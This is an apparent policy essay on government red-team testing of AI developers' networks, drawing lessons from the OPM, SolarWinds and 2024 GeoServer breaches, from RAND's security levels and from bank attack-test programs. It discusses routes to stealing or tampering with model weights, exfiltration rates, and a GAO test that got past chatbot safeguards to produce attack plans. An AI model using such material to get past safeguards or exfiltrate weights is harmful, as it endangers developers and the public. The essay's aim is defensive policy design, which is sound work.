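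The OPM breach gave the clearest warning that agencies would not notice an attack like SolarWinds. EINSTEIN, the government's intrusion detection system, mostly looked for signatures of known attacks. According to FCW, the OPM intruders had been in the network for 10 months before EINSTEIN had signatures for their malicious software. Once OPM supplied the evidence, EINSTEIN helped US-CERT discover within two days that the personnel records were also at risk. Six days later, US-CERT found signs of the theft in old records of network traffic. EINSTEIN was therefore useful for tracing a known attack to other systems, but poorly suited to discovering a new one, such as a malicious software update that nobody had yet identified and that would have had no signature.

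Lawmakers knew about this limit but responded to the OPM breach by trying to deploy EINSTEIN more widely. In 2015, a Senate committee approved a bill to speed up the deployment. A year later, the House committee's majority recommended moving toward zero trust. That might have limited what the SolarWinds intruders could reach, though it would not have kept the SolarWinds update out.

### The base-rate objection

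Bad audits may have preceded these breaches simply because almost every agency had bad audits. To judge how well audits predict breaches, we also need to know how many agencies with bad audits were not breached.

The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A bad finding multiplies the odds of a breach by this ratio:

(share of breached agencies with bad findings) ÷ (share of unbreached agencies with bad findings)

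If 90 percent of unbreached agencies had bad findings, such findings could be at most about 1.1 times as common among breached agencies (100 ÷ 90). For an agency with an estimated 5 percent chance of a major breach in a given year, learning that it had bad findings would raise that estimate to at most about 5.5 percent.

The 90 percent figure is invented, but bad findings were common. The SEC Office of Inspector General reported in its fiscal 2014 evaluation that three of the agency's systems had not always had a current authorization and that external systems lacked multi-factor authentication. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FISMA 2014* (2014), which came two days after the OPM audit, reported significant weaknesses at the Transportation Department too. Barron-DiCamillo testified that OPM's networks in May 2014 were "not unlike other similarly situated agencies". GAO has considered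 information security a government-wide high-risk area since 1997.

The objection applies most strongly to GAO's supply chain report. None of the 23 agencies had fully adopted the practices, so that finding doesn't help predict which of them the SolarWinds intruders would choose.

FISMA ratings could predict breaches slightly better. About two-thirds of large agencies did not have effective security programs in fiscal 2023. If the share was the same among agencies that were not breached, a bad rating could multiply the odds of a breach by up to 1.5.

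Rarer findings could be much more informative. If only 20 percent of unbreached agencies let people reach their most sensitive records remotely with just a password, finding this weakness at an agency could multiply the odds of a breach by up to five, raising a 5 percent chance to about 21 percent. Auditors who want to identify the agencies in most danger should report how bad each weakness is and what it exposes, because many weaknesses exist at nearly every agency.

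Clean audits can also be more informative than bad ones. If 98 percent of breached agencies and 90 percent of unbreached ones had bad findings, a clean audit would multiply the odds of a breach by 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 0.2, and lower a 5 percent chance to about 1 percent. But this holds only if very few breached organizations had clean audits, and KeyPoint and USIS are reasons to doubt that.

### Using findings to decide what to repair

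A finding that applies to every agency doesn't help predict which one will be breached, but each agency should still fix the problem. The base-rate objection is therefore a good argument against using audits to rank agencies, but it does little to justify ignoring them.

The OPM case provides some evidence that earlier findings predicted the intrusion. Auditors had flagged the lack of two-factor authentication since at least 2013, and it helped shut the intruder out once OPM introduced it for remote log-ins. OPM found the later intrusion with a tool that US-CERT had recommended after the first one. By August 2017, OPM had carried out or made progress on 19 US-CERT recommendations, according to GAO's *OPM Has Improved Controls, but Further Efforts Are Needed* (2017).

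But a long list of findings is a poor guide to what to fix first. The 2014 audit contained 29 recommendations, and its summary listed the lack of multi-factor authentication last among 11 points. Esser called authentication one of the two most critical technical problems when he testified in June 2015, after the breach was public. An OPM manager reading the audit the previous November might reasonably have started with the 11 missing authorizations.

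The number of missing authorizations was also a poor measure of whether OPM was improving its security. It rose to as many as 23 in the next audit, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015*. OPM had paused its authorization work while it rebuilt its network in response to the breaches. Judged by that number, OPM's security got much worse in the same year that it expelled the intruder and strengthened its log-ins.

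OPM was slow to fix its security weaknesses even after the breach. By September 2018, it had carried out 51 of GAO's 80 recommendations, according to SecurityWeek's *OPM Security Improves, Many Issues Still Unresolved*.

### A federal agency breached in July 2024

A more recent intrusion illustrates both the objection and the reply. On July 11, 2024, intruders got into a federal civilian agency through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps and other geographic data. They entered a second server through the same flaw on July 24 and stayed unnoticed for about three weeks, according to CISA's September 2025 account.

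The intrusion resembled SILENTSHIELD, in which CISA's red team also entered an agency through an unpatched public server and the defenders also missed alerts. The flaw had been public for 11 days when the intruders first used it, and the agency had not patched it on either server. Its security software raised an alert on July 15, but nobody saw it because staff did not review alerts continuously. CISA published the SILENTSHIELD advisory on July 11, the day the intruders got in.

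Nobody could have used those findings to pick out this agency, because unpatched servers and unread alerts were common across the government. Outsiders also can't compare its ratings with those of other agencies, because CISA did not name it. Checking compliance with patching deadlines would not have identified it either. On July 15, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that agencies must fix and gave them until early August, so the agency was still within its deadline when the intruders entered the second server.

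The findings are more useful for deciding what to fix than for predicting intrusions. The agency could not have acted on the SILENTSHIELD advisory before the first break-in, but the advice to read alerts was already years old. If someone had read the July 15 alert and recognized it as a sign of an attack, the agency would have had nine days to protect its second server.

Selection partly explains the close fit, because CISA published this case for its lessons. An intrusion through a previously unknown flaw would have fit the earlier findings less well, at least on how the intruders got in.

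## What the record implies for government testing of AI developers

Some advocates of stronger AI security want a legally authorized government team to attack AI developers' systems to see whether an intruder could copy model weights or secretly alter a model. As of December 2026, no US law appears to require such tests. The closest measure is a presidential memorandum from June that provides for joint red-team exercises with companies that agree to them.

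### What governments test now

The US and UK government AI institutes mainly test models, not the defenses of the companies that make them. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release, but did not cover every leading developer or provide for publishing the results.

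Britain's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the institute had built. That is evidence of what an attacker could do with these models, but not of whether an attacker could steal them from OpenAI.

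Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, created a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

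GAO has also tested AI products. Its investigators got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and developed detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*. The test was adversarial, but it targeted services that anyone can use.

The June memorandum, NSPM-11, goes further by giving the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, or until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships can include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. There appears to be no public account of such an exercise, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the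 White House was already working with companies on secret safety measures in August (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

In September 2026, six companies also signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, but it was only "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor hired to monitor model safety might never try to break into the company's network.

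### Bills and proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill would also include civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the sponsors' summary, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Neither account mentions attacks on the companies' own networks. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

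Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations instead of government testers. The July version of FRONTIER counted unauthorized access to model weights as a "critical safety incident" (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). An earlier Senate bill would have the Energy Department run red teams with skills "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors", but they would try to get past a model's safeguards.

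Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a federal testing role in October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In a letter, she and Senator Mike Rounds also urged the administration to require independent testing, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). The letter was also mostly about models.

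A policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), comes closer to proposing a government attack test. It would place federal examiners inside the companies with full access to facilities and models, partly to test whether safeguards protect each model from theft. Its precedents are the examiners at large banks and nuclear plants and the Pentagon staff stationed in weapons factories. Those people mostly inspect, so the proposed examiners could do their job as described without staging an attack.

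| Measure | Who tests | What they test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Models' cyber abilities | In force; voluntary |
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies, with the companies | Possibly the companies' own security | In force; voluntary |
| White House accord | Auditors the companies hire | Model safety and internal controls | Agreed; not legally binding |
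| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Independent verification organizations | Mainly models | Not law |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | Safeguards, including those against theft | Proposal |

### RAND's security levels

Much of the discussion of weight theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. It described 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels by the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

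- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals making opportunistic attacks.
- Level 3: criminal groups and insiders.
- Level 4: ordinary operations by the most capable states' hackers.
- Level 5: those states' highest-priority operations.

RAND's level 3 attackers are comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and its level 5 attackers to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND thought no developer could reach level 5 security without help from the national security agencies. It recommended that developers hire outside red teams able to imitate the relevant attackers, but did not say these had to be government teams. NSPM-11 later provided for government participation.

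These levels resemble the Pentagon's threat tiers, so a test of them has the same limits. If a red team working at the moderate tier stole the weights, that would disprove a developer's claim to be at level 4. Failing to steal them would not prove the claim, because the team could not attack as a leading state would.

### Duties to protect model weights

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign its safety and security chapter to state which attackers they intend to resist. It lists network red-teaming as one way to check their defenses. Developers choose the testers, so they can meet this commitment without being tested by a government red team.

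California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on disclosure. Before they became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the bills as requiring large developers to publish documents explaining their security measures, among other things. Similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and some foreign rules, also emphasize published frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

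The state laws' definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or property loss, while the definition in a June 2026 federal draft did not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A spy who copied model weights and kept them secret might cause no such harm for years, so the company might have no duty under the state definitions to report the theft, even if it noticed.

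### Attack tests of banks

Financial regulators have shown that a government can arrange realistic attacks on private companies. Since 2014, British regulators have overseen CBEST, a program in which testers attack a bank's live systems using intelligence about its likely attackers. The bank hires one accredited company to collect the intelligence and another to carry out the attack. The regulators agree on the targets and follow up on the repairs. Only a small group at the bank, much like CISA's trusted agents, knows about the test.

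Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required the more important financial firms, as selected by regulators, to undergo such threat-led tests at least every three years. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, and afterward the attackers and defenders review the results together. The regulator then certifies that the test followed the rules, not that the firm is secure.

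The Bank of England's recent summaries of security tests at British banks, which name no firms, describe familiar weaknesses: weak passwords, excessive access rights, unpatched or badly configured systems, and poor detection. Testers find these problems even though banks have strong reasons to protect themselves and regulators have examined their security for years, so AI developers should not expect to be free of them merely because they are private companies with money to spend.

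The British and EU bank tests show that testers can attack important live systems under agreed rules without routinely causing disasters. But the testers work for private companies, and bank regulators have power that no US agency has over an AI developer, because a bank needs a license to operate. The tests therefore support a law requiring attack tests more than they support having government employees carry them out.

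### Early tests will probably get in

Red teams found serious flaws in nearly every weapon program they tested, and CISA's teams got into large civilian networks through a single unpatched server or one phishing message. AI developers also have employees who read email and suppliers whose software may have flaws, so the first government team to attack an AI developer would probably get into part of its network.

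The main objection is that AI developers may be much better defended than federal agencies. They can pay security staff far more, and DOT&E found that well-funded and well-trained defenders tended to do better. Their networks are also newer than many of the government's. These advantages are a good reason to expect fewer passwords left unchanged for eight years, but a weaker reason to expect that an outsider can't get in, since even the well-defended British banks had basic weaknesses.

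Breaking into an AI developer's network is also only the first stage of stealing its model weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 90 percent chance of entering the network, a 50 percent chance of then reaching the research systems, a 20 percent chance of getting from there to the weights, and a 50 percent chance of then copying them out. Its chance of stealing the weights is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4.5 percent. A headline saying only that the team "broke in" would badly overstate the risk of theft.

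A developer has an advantage over an agency like OPM, which has to let many employees read its sensitive records. Model weights are a small set of files that few people need to copy, so a developer can keep them on a limited number of machines and watch those machines closely, as RAND recommended.

The size of a model's files also helps defenders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a gigabit per second, an intruder could copy it out in a little over two hours. If the company limited traffic leaving the machines that store the model to a megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days. In SILENTSHIELD, an agency's tools failed to flag 8 gigabytes of unusual traffic, but that is less than 1 percent of a terabyte. The limit would help less if the intruder could turn it off, compress the files, or steal a smaller model.

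A test of weight theft would also miss other losses, such as those from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the NSA, FBI and CISA warned in September 2026 about large-scale Chinese distillation efforts. A competitor can distill a model through the ordinary service, so a developer might keep every copy of its weights safe and still lose some of what makes them valuable.

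Measuring how much data is transferred is less effective against tampering, because an attacker might need to make only a small change to a model, its training data or its code. Testers could ask the company to train a small model for the test, then try to alter it without being noticed. A good result would be reassuring only if the company protected that model the same way it protects its real ones.

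If testers get in on most first tests, regulators should not treat entry alone as proof that a company is unusually careless. Entry would also do little to show which developer was worst, for the same reason that bad audits did little to show which agencies intruders would breach. How far the team got and how skilled it had to be would be better grounds for a penalty. The company and the testers should agree in advance on the permitted targets and what counts as success, to avoid a dispute like the one between the Commerce Department's inspector general and the Census Bureau.

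### Certificates and published frameworks

Military networks could meet most security standards and still do poorly against red teams. Two of OPM's contractors had passed their security reviews before or during the intrusions. A developer's security certificate or published description of its safeguards should therefore not count as proof that its model weights are safe.

Most existing duties produce this kind of evidence. Under SB 53 and the other state laws, the public learns what a company says it does. Auditors under the White House accord may check some of those statements, but the companies hire the auditors. A developer could also claim RAND's level 3 because it had installed every recommended control, rather than because a team as skilled as the attackers that level is meant to stop had failed to get the model's weights.

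Certificates still have some use, because ordinary controls did stop simple attacks on military networks, and an auditor can check thousands of machines while a red team examines only the few it passes through. A regulator could sensibly use audits to find missing controls and red team attacks to test whether the existing ones work. If it could afford only one, it would learn more about the risk of theft from the attacks, provided the testers were good enough.

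Red teams have been attacking networks for decades, and it is usually clear whether a team got the file it was after. Opponents of government testing sometimes argue that the necessary tests do not exist yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, gives this as the reason for licensing private verifiers instead of funding CAISI to do the work. The argument is reasonable for a model's behavior, since nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a model safe, but it is much weaker for network security.

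### Whether the company notices

A test that ended as soon as the team got in would miss the most consistent weakness in the government's own networks, which was that defenders failed to notice intruders.

An AI developer's security staff should not know when the red team will attack. A few trusted executives would know and could stop the test if something went wrong. Observers should record separately what set off alarms and what the staff recognized as an attack, and note whether the staff stopped the red team before it reached the model weights.

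The team should not remove real weights, because the government would then have another copy to protect. It could instead take a decoy file of the same size from the same storage, as the Interior Department's testers did with fake personal records. The company must protect the decoy exactly as it protects a real model, or the test will make its security look better or worse than it is.

During an unannounced test, the company's staff might shut down a service that hospitals or banks depend on, or call the FBI. CISA's test of an infrastructure operator showed the first risk, because stopping the team would have required the operator to disable hundreds of systems. The trusted executives can prevent the worst outcomes, but each time they step in, the government learns less from the test about what the staff would have done alone.

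Skilled analysts probably recognize more attacks, but only if the software is set up to produce alerts and those alerts reach them. A company that pays high salaries would therefore not necessarily do better than a government agency.

### Retesting in systems that change quickly

Some weapon programs left known flaws unfixed, and many of the repairs DC3 tested did not work. A company's statement that it has fixed a flaw is therefore much weaker evidence than a second attempt to exploit it.

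Developers might object that their systems change too fast for this to be useful. By the time testers return, a company may have moved to new data centers and replaced the software they attacked. Some old findings would then be irrelevant, and making engineers fix a system they are about to retire would waste their time.

Changes to a developer's systems can bring old mistakes back. Engineers who build a new computing cluster in a hurry may copy the last one's settings, including the insecure ones. Retests should therefore look for the same kind of weakness in the new system, as well as the exact flaw in what remains of the old one. Fast change is also a reason to test more often. A bank might reasonably go three years between test attacks, but a leading AI developer's most valuable models are less than three years old.

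Continuous access, like that of the Pentagon's persistent opposing force or the embedded examiners that several proposals describe, would be one solution. However, examiners who spend years inside one company could become familiar to its defenders. At the agency in SILENTSHIELD, the defenders had learned to catch their own in-house teams but missed CISA's. Long-serving examiners may also stop noticing things a newcomer would find odd, so an outside team should still attack the company from time to time.

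Records of unfixed flaws would be very useful to a spy. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target, and the OPM breach shows that the danger is real. Testers would need to keep as little of this information as possible and protect it at least as well as the developer protects its model weights.

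### Counts of tests and outcomes

The public can't calculate a success rate from two decades of government red-team reports. A new program could avoid this problem by publishing from the start how many tests it runs and how many teams reach the weights or the decoy.

Government tests of AI developers would produce a small sample, because there are only roughly five frontier developers (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). If a team attacked each of the five once and never reached the model weights, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent, because at that rate all five attacks would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.55^5). If 15 out of 15 attacks failed, the upper limit would be about 18 percent. Even that limit assumes that the tests are independent and the developers are similar, but the five companies differ, and repeated tests of the same company are not independent.

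There are so few AI developers that readers might also guess which one did badly, and a wrong guess could harm another company. Pooling or delaying the results would help, though results about AI developers would lose value faster than results about ships.

A stronger objection to anonymity is that customers and governments need to know which developer has the problem. GAO named the chatbots whose safeguards its investigators bypassed. But knowing that a company's network is weak doesn't enable people to fix it, and could help an attacker choose a target. Naming the company seems more justified if it has had a fair chance to make repairs and hasn't made them.

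### Consent and legal authority

CISA can test a civilian agency without asking permission, but it has no such power over private companies. A team that entered a developer's network without permission or new legal authority could be breaking the law. Voluntary testing under NSPM-11 avoids this problem, but the companies that agree to it may be the ones most confident in their defenses. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern that the June order would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

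Consent also affects what the red team may test. A company could put its most important systems off-limits, as contractors' networks were in some weapon tests, and then truthfully report that the red team had failed. Developers often use data centers owned by others, whose permission the team would also need. For years the Defense Department could not assess the commercial clouds that held its data, even after its contracts called for such tests.

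Congress could solve both problems by requiring the largest developers to accept attack tests and to write the testers' access into their cloud contracts. A voluntary program could start sooner and would let the testers learn how these companies work. Its results should list the companies that refused and the systems that were excluded.

Another difficulty with using the national security agencies is that they could be customers of the developers they test, because NSPM-11 also directs them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA has the most relevant skills in the government, but a developer might reasonably worry about what else the agency would do with a map of the company's network. Developers might be more willing to accept a separate agency that only does testing and has no use for the models.

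### Finding enough testers

A testing program would not need an especially large staff. If ten testers spent six months of each year attacking each of five developers, the program would need 25 full-time testers, plus observers and managers. By one account, the cancellation of CISA contracts in 2025 removed more than 100 people from this kind of work.

Finding good enough testers would be harder. The Pentagon's certified teams could not routinely imitate advanced attackers in fiscal 2019, and they have since lost experienced members to companies that pay more. AI developers would compete for the same people. A weak team would do harm if the company then cited the team's failure to break in as evidence of good security.

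The Institute for Security and Technology thought that, because there are so few companies to assess, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a market of private assessors. It also noted that a federal testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a federal draft from June 2026 would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, mainly to oversee private auditors.

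A mix of government staff and private testers might work better than either alone. As with the banks, accredited private testers could do most of the attacking, while a small government staff chose the objectives, supplied intelligence about foreign states and checked the results. The government should pay or assign the testers, since a company that picks its own attacker has an incentive to choose a weak one. For attacks at RAND's two highest levels, the team would probably still need people and tools from the intelligence agencies.

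AI agents may reduce the shortage. Models that can beat Britain's hardest cyber range could probably also help a government team repeat routine attacks often and cheaply. Real attackers will have agents too, so a team without them would be simulating outdated attacks.
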